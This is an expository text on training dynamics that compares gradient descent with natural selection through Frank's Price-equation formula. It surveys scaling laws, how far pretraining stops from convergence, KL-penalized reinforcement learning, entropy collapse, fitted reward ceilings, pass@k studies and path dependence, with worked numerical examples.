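Despite these differences, Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, argues that selection and most learning algorithms share one mathematical structure. He writes the change in a set of parameters, which may be an organism's traits or a network's weights, as

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The force f is the slope of performance with respect to each parameter. The metric M determines how far a given force moves the parameters. The bias b covers other systematic changes, such as momentum, which keeps the parameters moving in the direction of recent steps. The noise ξ has an average of zero.

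| Process | Force | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | slope of fitness across the population | variances and covariances of the traits |
| Gradient descent | slope at the current weights | the learning rate |
| Newton's method | slope at the current weights | inverse of the curvature at the current weights |

Suppose relative fitness rises by 0.5 for each unit of a trait, and the trait's variance is 0.04. Selection then raises the trait's mean by 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02. Gradient descent with a slope of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.04 changes a weight by the same amount.

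A population with no variation left in a trait has a metric of zero for that trait, so it can't change however steep the slope is. A model whose learning rate has fallen to zero can't change either. Both stop while improvement is still possible, but the population stops because selection or chance has used up its variation, while the model stops because its developer chose the learning-rate schedule. Frank notes that strong selection tends to use up the variation it depends on, and that some algorithms avoid this by deliberately maintaining a spread of candidates.

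Frank derives his formula from the Price equation, which describes a population. If we apply that equation literally to a single network, the covariance term is zero, because one set of weights has no variance. All the change then falls into the transmission term, which for organisms covers everything except selection. To extend the formula to a single network, Frank imagines a population concentrated ever more closely around its mean. The slope across the population becomes a gradient at one point, and he replaces the vanishing covariances with a metric from another source, such as the learning rate. The formula keeps the same form, but a developer chooses a quantity that variation among organisms determines in biology.

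Frank also suggests that noise makes gradient descent more like a population process. When the noise is large compared with the gradient, the weights wander, and the settings they pass through resemble a population spread over the same region. The resemblance is limited because these settings exist one after another. They don't compete, and better ones don't leave more copies.

Frank calls the formula "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts" and says that it is not an empirical hypothesis. It would fit a training run that failed badly as well as one that found the best possible weights. He does prove that, to a first approximation, selection raises performance at each step at least as much as any other change in frequencies of the same size, on a particular measure of distance between populations. But this result covers only single steps, and a series of them can still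 lead into a shallow valley in the loss.

The formalism therefore describes one round of change, as Grafen's Link 3 does, and supports a comparison with that link better than any claim about where training ends. Predicting the endpoint would require knowing the shape of the loss, the starting weights, the learning rate schedule and how much of the signal remains after sampling. Frank's claim that plain gradient descent typically leads to the nearest local optimum relies on separate knowledge of how descent behaves on a loss surface, since the formula would hold even if descent led somewhere else.

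## How far pretraining stops from its limit

To estimate how much further a pretraining run could have gone, researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, fit a formula to the final losses, and extrapolate it to runs that nobody has made. These formulas, called scaling laws, also help developers decide when to stop training.

### Why developers stop early

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion weights, or parameters, and found that the loss roughly followed

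L = (N₀/N)^0.076 + (S₀/S)^0.76

where N is the number of parameters, S is the number of training steps, and N₀ and S₀ are fitted constants. The first term is the loss that a model of that size would reach at convergence. The second is the excess that remains after S steps.

The compute that a run needs is roughly proportional to N × S. Suppose a developer makes the model 1 per cent larger and trains it for 1 per cent fewer steps, which keeps compute about the same. The first term of the loss falls by about 0.076 per cent and the second rises by about 0.76 per cent. The swap stops lowering the loss when these changes cancel, which happens when the second term is a tenth of the first. The most efficient run therefore ends with its loss about 10 per cent above the converged value. Training for longer would lower the loss, but using the same compute on a larger model stopped earlier would lower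 it more.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) agreed with Kaplan and colleagues that efficient training stops early, but disagreed about when. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that both should grow about 3.2 times. They attributed part of the disagreement to Kaplan and colleagues' use of the same learning rate schedule for every model. A loss measured partway through a run came from a model whose learning rate was still high, which made short runs look worse than they would have with schedules matched to their length.

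To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with the same compute. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, although the best ratio depends on the training text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a best ratio of about 10 to 12 on newer datasets.

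### The distance to an extrapolated floor

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula to their final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text can't be predicted perfectly. The second term is the extra loss that the best possible network with N parameters would have. The third term is there because training takes a finite number of steps on a finite sample, so the network does not converge.

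The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla they give

406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 = 0.08 from finite size

410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 0.16 from finite data

and a total loss of about 1.94. How far Chinchilla fell short depends on the feasible set. If the set contains every setting of its 70 billion weights, the shortfall is 0.16, which means that the typical probability it gave to the correct token was about 15 per cent lower than the best such network would give. If the set contains every possible predictor, the shortfall is 0.25.

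On these figures, halving the data term would take 12 times as much text, and no finite amount would remove it. Like the fitness of Lenski's bacteria, the loss keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) checked the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. Without the original data, they recovered 240 runs from the positions and colours of points in a published figure. They found that rounding the exponents for publication had distorted the formula's predictions, and they also found a better fit than the unrounded original. The table adds a fourth fit, from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), based on runs trained on a different collection of text.

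| Fit | Floor (E) | Chinchilla's excess from finite size | Chinchilla's excess from finite data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.69 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 1.87 | 0.078 | 0.077 | 2.02 |

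The first three fits concern the same text and give losses for Chinchilla within 0.05 of one another, but they differ on how much lower the loss could have gone. With unlimited data, a network of Chinchilla's size would reach a loss of 1.77 according to the published values and 1.90 according to the refit, whose data term is roughly half as large.

The refit also suggests how far short of convergence an efficient run should stop. The argument about swapping parameters for steps applies here too, so compute is best allocated when α times the size term equals β times the data term. The exponents α and β are nearly equal in the refit, so a compute-optimal model has about as much excess loss from finite data as from finite size.

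The original fit was wrong because it, too, stopped before convergence. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over training runs instead of summing them, which made the fitting algorithm halt too soon. The resulting formula recommended about 70 tokens per parameter, while their other two methods gave about 20. To measure their uncertainty, they repeated the fit on resampled data. Those fits also halted near their starting values, and their results were so close together that converged fits would have needed some 600,000 training runs to agree as closely. Close agreement between fits is therefore poor evidence that any of them has converged.

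Better fitting doesn't fully solve the problem. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied the standard procedure to four published sets of runs and then searched for other curves that fitted each set at least as well. The curves' estimates of the compute a model would need to reach a target loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. They differed partly because the standard procedure had missed the best fit. But in an artificial example, two curves within 1 per cent of the best possible fit still gave estimates that differed by a factor of 75.

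Data can barely constrain the floor. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, fitted a related formula to models of three sizes. They required the floor to be at least 0.5, and the fitted value was exactly 0.5. When they removed the requirement, the floor fell to between 0 and 0.3 and the formula fitted just as well. Even so, the formula predicted the losses of a model three times larger to within 0.3 per cent. A scaling law can therefore be good enough to plan the next run without determining where the loss would end up.

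### Small models trained for longer

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimizes the loss for a given training budget, but developers also pay every time someone uses the model. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) explains that a smaller model costs less per query, so training one far past the compute-optimal point can be worthwhile. This is now standard practice among developers who publish their figures. Huang and colleagues checked 257 models with reported parameter and training token counts. The medians below are for dense models, which use all their weights for every token.

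| Parameters | Median training tokens per parameter |
|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 6,800 |
| 1 to 10 billion | 1,040 |
| 10 to 100 billion | 210 |

Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B, a 2025 model, was trained on 6 trillion tokens, or about 860 per parameter.

Developers call these models overtrained, but their loss may still be falling. Huang and colleagues trained a model with 134 million parameters for various lengths of time, and tuned the settings for each amount of text. The loss was 2.69 at 12.5 tokens per parameter, 2.53 at 50, 2.42 at 200 and 2.36 at 800. Each fourfold increase in training lowered the loss by about 60 per cent as much as the one before. At 1,600 tokens per parameter, 80 times Chinchilla's ratio, the loss had reached 2.34 and was still falling. (These ratios leave out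 the parameters that encode the vocabulary.)

For a model with Llama 3 8B's size and data, the refitted formula gives an excess of 0.17 from finite size and only 0.03 from finite data. Such a model would be much closer than Chinchilla to the best that its own weights allow, but further from an ideal predictor. The 0.03 is unreliable, however. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found that the 2022 formula errs most when size and data are badly out of proportion. When tested on longer training than it had been fitted to, the formula had average errors of 1.4 and 2.0 per cent on two grids of runs. On a loss near 2, that is 0.03 to 0.04, as large as the estimated excess from finite data.

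Videau and colleagues attribute those errors to the assumption that model size and data affect the loss independently. They therefore raise the sum of the size and data terms to a fitted power, which cuts the errors by more than half. In their formula, the loss at each model size still approaches a limit as data increases.

That limit assumes an endless supply of new text. If developers repeat the same text, the model learns less from each pass. In Huang and colleagues' formula, no amount of repetition can improve a model with 100 different tokens per parameter more than about 16 times as much new text would, though they tested only up to four passes. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) finds that the best number of passes stays around 16 if text and parameters grow in proportion. Anyone who claims that a model stopped short of its limit should therefore specify whether further training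 would use new text or repeat the old.

### A limit that takes for ever

In some problems, we know exactly what training converges to and can prove that no realistic run gets close. Suppose a classifier has to separate two groups of points, and the data are separable, meaning that some straight line has one group entirely on each side. Usually many lines do this, and the maximum-margin line is the one farthest from its nearest point. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that gradient descent on the usual classification loss turns the dividing line towards the maximum-margin line, even though the loss has no term for the margin.

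A small example shows how slowly this happens. Put a positive example at (2, 1) and a negative one at (−1, 0), and consider only lines through the origin. The vertical line has the largest margin, because tilting it in either direction brings it closer to (−1, 0). The classifier has two weights, w₁ and w₂. It gives a point (x, y) the score w₁x + w₂y and labels the point positive if the score is above zero. With an exponential loss, which the theorem also covers, the total loss is

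L = e^−(2w₁ + w₂) + e^−w₁

If both weights start at zero and the steps are very small, w₁ grows roughly as ln t, where t is the training time, while w₂ levels off at (ln 4)/3, or about 0.46. The line therefore tilts away from the vertical by about 0.46/ln t radians.

| Training time | Loss | Tilt |
|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 10⁻³ | 3.8° |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.9° |
| 10¹² | 10⁻¹² | 1.0° |

Halving the tilt requires squaring the training time, because ln t² = 2 ln t. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) gives the same 1/log t rate for the general case and notes that the limit is the same for every starting point, if the steps are small enough. But the starting point can still strongly affect the result of a finite run. If w₂ starts at 5 in this example, the tilt is still 36° at t = 10³ and 10° at t = 10¹².

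Judged only by the labels it gives the two points, this classifier is perfect almost from the start. But it never minimizes its loss, because making both weights larger always lowers the loss a little more. No setting of the weights is best, so if the feasible set contains every setting, nothing in it could be an as-if maximizer of the objective.

Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow turning helps explain why further training can help after a classifier makes no errors on its training data, even if its loss on new data is rising. As the weights grow, the classifier assigns higher probability to its remaining wrong answers on new data, which raises the loss, but the line may still be moving to a better position. Their proof covers linear classifiers and one restricted kind of deep network, but not the pretraining of language models, whose loss on new text has a floor above zero.

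### Weights that keep moving

The learning rate also affects where training can settle, and a large one can rule out the better of two valleys. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature c, a step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηc. If c is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. In the single-weight network from the first section, the deep valley has a curvature of 72. The weight settled there at a learning rate of 0.01, where the limit is 200, but kept jumping from side to side at 0.03, where the limit is about 67. The shallow valley has a curvature of 36, so the weight could have settled there at either learning rate.

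Real networks tend to move towards this threshold during training. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its most sharply curved direction, rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays near it without training diverging. When the researchers lowered the learning rate, sharpness rose again until it reached the new threshold. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the loss in this regime as oscillating but converging in the long run, with a final sharpness just below 2/η, and reproduces this behaviour in a function simple enough to analyse mathematically. So where a run settles, if it does, depends partly on the learning rate the developer chose.

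In the large image classifier that Zhang, Li and colleagues studied, the average loss stopped changing while the weights kept moving. The network's behaviour may still have stayed much the same, because many settings of the weights can produce similar outputs. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) argues that some measurements of a network's predictions can settle into a stable statistical pattern, whatever its starting weights, even if the weights never converge. But a network's behaviour can also change completely after its training score has levelled off.

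### When more training changes behaviour

The best-known case is grokking. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on artificial problems, such as arithmetic tables with some of the entries held back. In some runs, a network fitted its training examples while doing no better than chance on the held-back ones, then reached perfect accuracy on those too much later in training. Someone who stopped training at the first point would have had a network that had memorized answers but could not yet work out new ones, even though its training score was already nearly perfect.

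Grokking depends on the set-up. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in the arithmetic-like tasks where it was first seen. According to *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), the starting weights, the strength of the pattern in the data, the amount of data and any penalty on large weights together determine whether generalization is delayed and for how long.

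It's less clear what grokking would mean for a language model. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out that most pretraining goes through its text only about once, so there is no long period of training after the model has memorized everything. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) looks for a similar delay in models with 35 to 130 million parameters. It divides test items on five points of English grammar by the model's exposure to them in the training text. Accuracy became high on the exposed items first and on the others later. These are very small models early in training, so the result doesn't show that large models stop training just before a new ability would appear.

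Further training can also remove an ability. A model can label a new example by using a few labelled examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning, or by relying on labels stored in its weights during training. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on artificial data for which both strategies give correct answers. The models first learned to use the prompt, then gradually switched to relying on their weights, and the training loss fell throughout. The paper repeats the experiment with several model sizes and datasets.

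The later model is better at its training objective, but it would do worse if a prompt gave familiar things new labels, because only the prompt would contain the right answer. Singh and colleagues therefore ask how long developers should overtrain small models. Further training brings a model closer to maximizing its objective, but it doesn't necessarily improve everything the model could already do.

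In-context learning doesn't always fade. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that the two strategies help each other develop as well as compete. In-context learning appears first because it is faster to learn, then gives way because the data favour the other strategy in the long run. When the researchers changed the data so that the item to be labelled matched one of the examples in the prompt, this long-run preference disappeared and in-context learning persisted. So we can't tell from the number of training steps alone which strategy a model will be using when training stops.

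### What outsiders can know about closed models

Outsiders can't apply a scaling law to a model unless its developer publishes both its size and its number of training tokens. Even then, they would need suitable constants, which depend on the text, the way it is divided into tokens, and the training method. Chinchilla's constants could give a badly wrong answer for a 2026 model. The medians from Huang and colleagues can't replace undisclosed figures, because their sample includes only models whose developers disclosed both.

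Outsiders can still be fairly confident that pretraining of these models stopped short of the lowest loss their weights allow. Every scaling law discussed here implies this for any finite run, and a developer with a limited budget has no reason to spend it on the last small improvements. This supports the second premise of the argument about trained models, at least for pretraining. But outsiders can't tell whether the shortfall for a particular closed model is closer to 0.16 or 0.03.

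The developer could learn more by resuming training from a late checkpoint on new text and comparing the model's behaviour and loss before and after. This would show what the extra training changed, but the developer would still have to extrapolate to estimate the loss floor. Developers also train most models that people use on a different objective after pretraining, so the distance from the pretraining limit describes only part of what shaped these models.

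## What reinforcement learning converges to

A reinforcement learning run can converge fully and still leave a model well short of the highest reward. One reason is that developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from a reference policy, usually a copy of the model from before this stage of training. The penalty helps keep training stable and limits how far the model can exploit flaws in the reward, but it also changes the policy that training converges to.

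### The optimum under a penalty

With a penalty of weight β, training raises

J(π) = Σ π(a)r(a) − β Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/π₀(a)]

where π₀ is the reference policy. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π₀. It is zero if the two policies are the same and positive otherwise.

To find the policy that maximizes J, we multiply each output's reference probability by the exponential of its reward divided by β:

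π*(a) = π₀(a)e^(r(a)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of these products over all outputs, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(a) = β ln[π*(a)/π₀(a)] + β ln Z. If we substitute this into J, the reference probabilities cancel:

J(π) = β ln Z − β Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/π*(a)]

The remaining sum is the divergence of π from π*, which is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) proves this for β = 1. It interprets π* as the result of updating the reference policy on evidence from the rewards.

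Suppose the reference policy gives one output a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, their rewards are 0 and 1 respectively, and β is 0.5. Multiplying each probability by e^(reward/β) gives 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9 and 0.1 × e² = 0.739. These sum to 1.639, so the rewarded output ends up with a probability of 0.739/1.639, or about 0.45. The table also shows the result when the rewarded output starts with a probability of one in a million.

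| Penalty weight | Final probability, starting from 0.1 | Final probability, starting from one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.000003 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.000007 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | almost 1 | 0.998 |

With β at 0.5, the converged policy gets a reward of 0.45 out of a possible 1, and further training would not change it. This policy maximizes the training objective, J, at 0.25, but not the reward. A policy that always gave the rewarded output would have a J of −0.15, lower than the untrained reference policy's 0.10.

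Stopping early can have the same effect as a penalty. Under the unpenalized replicator equation, each output's probability after time t is proportional to π₀(a)e^(r(a)t). At t = 1/β this is exactly π*, so in the example an unpenalized run stopped at t = 2 would produce the same policy as a converged run with the penalty. Real training doesn't follow the replicator equation exactly, but *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit penalties often make little practical difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance from the reference. We therefore can't always tell from a model's behaviour whether its training converged.

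Developers who train models to reason often leave the penalty out. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) omits it because recent work found its effect on reasoning tasks negligible or harmful. But even a tiny penalty affects how a model divides its probability among equally good outputs. Suppose two correct answers start with probabilities of 0.06 and 0.04, and all other answers are wrong. As β shrinks towards zero, the penalized optimum approaches 0.6 and 0.4, which preserves their ratio. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that with no penalty, the policy collapses onto whichever correct option was most probable at the start. Both policies earn the same reward, but the second has lost an alternative that might be useful on another problem.

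### Entropy collapse

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. For a single choice it is −Σ π(a) ln π(a), which is 0 if the model always picks the same token and 0.69 if it picks two tokens equally often. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and coding, and tracked their average entropy per token. They used no reference penalty by default. Entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero, while accuracy on test problems rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 training steps accounted for 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the improvement in performance.

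They found that one formula fitted these runs closely:

R = b − ae^H

R is test performance, H is entropy, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and its training data. Performance reaches its maximum, b − a, when entropy is zero. By this formula, a model whose entropy has fallen from 0.6 to 0.1 has made 87 per cent of the improvement available to it. When Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 36 steps of runs with one family of models, it predicted performance over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point.

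Entropy falls because reward usually reinforces tokens that were already probable. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, training without a penalty first raises entropy from 0.33 to 0.69, as the rewarded output catches up, and then lowers it towards zero. If the common output had earned the reward instead, entropy would only have fallen. Cui and colleagues show that, for a simplified softmax policy, the change in entropy at each step is roughly

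−η × C[ln π(a), π(a)A(a)]

where η is the learning rate, C is the covariance and A(a) is the output's advantage. In a test run this covariance stayed positive throughout. It was larger on easy problems, where the model's confidence was a better guide to whether it was right.

Cui and colleagues tried to stabilize entropy by adding a bonus for it. The bonus had little effect when its coefficient was small, and made entropy explode when the coefficient was 0.01. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable but didn't improve performance. A penalty for moving away from the reference policy also stabilized entropy but made performance worse.

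Their own two methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, target the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Clip-Cov ignores the updates from a small random selection of these tokens, while KL-Cov penalizes large changes in the probabilities of the targeted tokens. On seven mathematics benchmarks, a model with 32 billion parameters averaged 45.8 per cent accuracy with ordinary GRPO, 50.3 with Clip-Cov and 52.2 with KL-Cov. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the averages were 38.6, 40.4 and 40.6.

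After the baseline's entropy had levelled off, KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high and produced better results. So the formula describes runs without such interventions, and its ceiling is not a limit on what the model could learn. Cui and colleagues doubt that the relation is universal. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also finds that performance can keep improving without entropy falling, and that the correlation between the two depends heavily on the task.

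Researchers disagree about whether the simplest remedy, an entropy bonus, helps. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that a coefficient of 0.005 gave better test results than 0.001, although Cui and colleagues had gained nothing from 0.005. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) says such bonuses offer little in language model training. Preventing collapse may not be enough either. In a run that *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes, loosening the limit on how much an update can raise a token's probability prevented collapse, but performance still stalled later.

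### How far this resembles used-up variation

When a policy has very low entropy, its answers to a prompt tend to earn equal rewards, which gives training no signal. Similarly, selection can no longer change a population once it has used up the heritable differences.

Reinforcement learning selects answers by how well they succeed, while entropy measures all variation among them. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and the agent stopped exploring. Even at 0.07 per token, the entropy of a 1,000-token answer totals 70, equivalent to about 10³⁰ equally likely answers. Most of these might differ only in wording, so entropy alone doesn't show whether a model has run out of useful alternatives.

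The loss is also easier to reverse in a model than in a population, which can recover a lost allele only through mutation or immigration. A developer can bring back a model's rare outputs by sampling more answers, flattening the probabilities or going back to an earlier checkpoint.

A model can even lose variety in its strategies on problems it never trained on. Cheng and colleagues analyse a theoretical model in which training strengthens the strategies that work on the most training problems, and this preference carries over to new problems that look similar. If the new problems need a different strategy, the model may stop using that strategy even though no reward on those problems has discouraged it.

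### Fitted ceilings

To predict where reward will level off, developers can fit curves to it, as they do for pretraining loss. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to compare training recipes this way. Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, without a reference penalty. Every 100 steps, the researchers measured the share of correct answers on 1,000 problems that they had held back. They then fitted an S-shaped curve:

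R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (C₅₀/C)^B]

R₀ is the model's initial pass rate and C is the compute used so far. A is the ceiling, C₅₀ is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

For the recommended recipe, ScaleRL, A was 0.610, C₅₀ was 2,542 GPU-hours and B was 1.92. With a larger batch, the values were 0.645, 10,909 and 1.70. By the formula, the first version has made 97 per cent of its eventual gain after 16,000 GPU-hours, and the second only 66 per cent. A developer who compared them early in training could therefore choose the one with the lower ceiling.

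Khatri and colleagues' longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half predicted the second half well, but the estimated ceiling on the pass rate depended on the type of curve. A power law fitted to the first half gave a ceiling of 1.0, or 0.74 if the fit left out more of the early training, while an S-shaped curve gave 0.645 either way. The pass rate flattened near 0.65, which supports the S-shaped curve within the range they tested.

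Three repeated runs suggested a margin of error of about 0.02 for the ceiling. Several changes moved it by more than that:

| Change | Ceiling before | Ceiling after |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the final layer | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Batch size from 768 to 2,048 | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| Maximum answer length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| A larger model | 0.610 | 0.710 |

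The choice of loss function also changed the ceiling in early tests. Dividing advantages by a different standard deviation made little difference, and changing the number of answers per prompt at a fixed batch size hardly altered the curves.

These effects depend on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues started from ScaleRL and reversed one choice at a time, every ceiling stayed within the margin of error, even without the more precise arithmetic. The changes mainly affected how quickly training approached the ceiling.

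Entropy was a poor predictor of these results. The runs with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048 had almost identical entropy at each step, but the run with the larger batch did much better on separate benchmarks.

A fitted ceiling therefore depends on the model, data and training recipe together. The same 8-billion-parameter model levelled off near 0.61 with one batch size and 0.645 with another, so the lower plateau can't have been the best the model's weights allowed.

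### Abilities beyond the base model

A model's pass rate can rise because training has taught it something new or only because training has made it more reliable at what it could already do. To distinguish between these, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

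Suppose a base model solves one problem 30 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning raises the first figure to 95 per cent and lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 16 to 47.5 per cent, but average pass@256 falls from over 99 to 50 per cent, because the base model would almost certainly solve the second problem at least once in 256 attempts.

Yue and colleagues found that, across models and tasks in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had enough attempts. In one experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 steadily fell. The base model also gave a high probability to answers the trained model had written, though this check covered only two problems. Because lucky guesses could inflate pass@k in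 mathematics, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. The base model had produced at least one sound solution to most of these problems.

Low entropy explained only part of the drop in pass@k. When Yue and colleagues flattened the trained model's probabilities until its entropy matched the base model's, pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Flattening makes every alternative more likely, so it can restore the amount of variety without bringing back the particular solutions that training suppressed. Sampling 32 answers per prompt during training instead of 8 also helped a little. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result.

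Some longer runs suggest that it might. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and reported solution strategies beyond those of its base model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports gains from prolonged training of a model of the same size, including 54.8 per cent on logic puzzles and 14.7 per cent on mathematics. Its method includes a penalty but periodically resets the reference policy. In the example with β = 0.5, the rewarded output's probability converges to 0.45. If a developer then made that policy the new reference, the probability would converge to 0.86, and to 0.98 after another reset. Resets can therefore remove a plateau that the penalty caused. But higher scores alone are compatible with either side's view of what training adds.

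Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained two models on mathematics and tested them with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Most often, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a task that the base model rarely solved, training raised one model's pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and its pass@1024 from 34 to 51 per cent. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on one coding benchmark.

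For each of 240 questions, they also compared the strategies in 16 answers from each model. The base model used an average of 3.24 distinct strategies per question and the trained model used 2.66, but 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16. This is weak evidence of new strategies, because a strategy that the base model uses 5 per cent of the time has a 44 per cent chance of not appearing in 16 answers. Cheng and colleagues prove that changing only the frequencies of existing strategies can make pass@k rise or fall.

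So we can't expect training to always narrow or always widen the range of problems a model can solve. These results also don't settle whether training can create a strategy that the base model lacks. A softmax model gives every possible answer some probability, so whether an answer is beyond the base model depends on how many attempts we allow the model.

### Finding the cause of a plateau

When reward stops rising, the cause may be a penalty, lost variety, the training recipe or true optimality. Different measurements can separate them.

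| Cause | Measurement | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Resume training with a weaker penalty or a new reference | Reward rises again |
| Lost variety | Compare pass@k before and after training | The earlier model solves problems that the trained one no longer does |
| Recipe | Train the same starting model on the same data with another recipe | Reward levels off higher |
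| Optimality | Compare reward with a known maximum | No gap remains |

The tests that involve more training need a control run that continues with the old settings, because very slow progress can look like a plateau. There can also be more than one cause. The last test requires a known maximum, which problems with checkable answers often have but rewards based on human judgement rarely do.

A developer can also test directly whether a penalized run has converged. At the optimum, r(a) − β ln[π(a)/π₀(a)] has the same value for every output. In the example, it is 0.247 for both outputs, though one earns a reward of 1 and the other 0. This equality resembles the absence of scope for selection in Grafen's proofs, with penalized reward in place of fitness. The developer could calculate the value for a sample of outputs, including some from the reference policy, since a collapsed model would rarely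 produce the alternatives itself. Large differences would mean that the policy had not reached the penalized optimum.

Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms without the penalty, so it can't explain their results. On held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems, the trained models' pass@1 was 43 to 44 points below the base model's pass@256, so they were far from reliably giving the correct answers that the base model could already find. The six algorithms gave similar results, but Khatri and colleagues' experiments show that other parts of the recipe, such as batch size or numerical precision, can matter. Finding out whether the recipe, the lost variety or the length of training caused the gap would require training the models again.

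## How early training shapes the final model

In the single-weight network from the first section, the starting weight determined which valley a run ended in. Starting weights can matter even when every run reaches the lowest possible loss. Consider a model with two weights that predicts w₁x + w₂y for an input (x, y). Its only training example is the input (1, 1) with a target of 2, so the loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², which is zero whenever the weights add up to 2. Each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant. With a learning rate of 0.05, each step removes a fifth of the remaining error.

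| Starting weights | Steps | Final weights | Loss | Prediction for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | (0.49, 0.49) | 1.05 | 0.49 |
| (0, 0) | unlimited | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (2, −1) | 3 | (2.24, −0.76) | 0.26 | 2.24 |
| (2, −1) | unlimited | (2.5, −0.5) | 0 | 2.5 |

After three steps, both runs still have some loss because training is incomplete, and further training would remove it. But because of path dependence, their predictions for the input (1, 0) would still differ however long training continued, approaching 1 in one run and 2.5 in the other.

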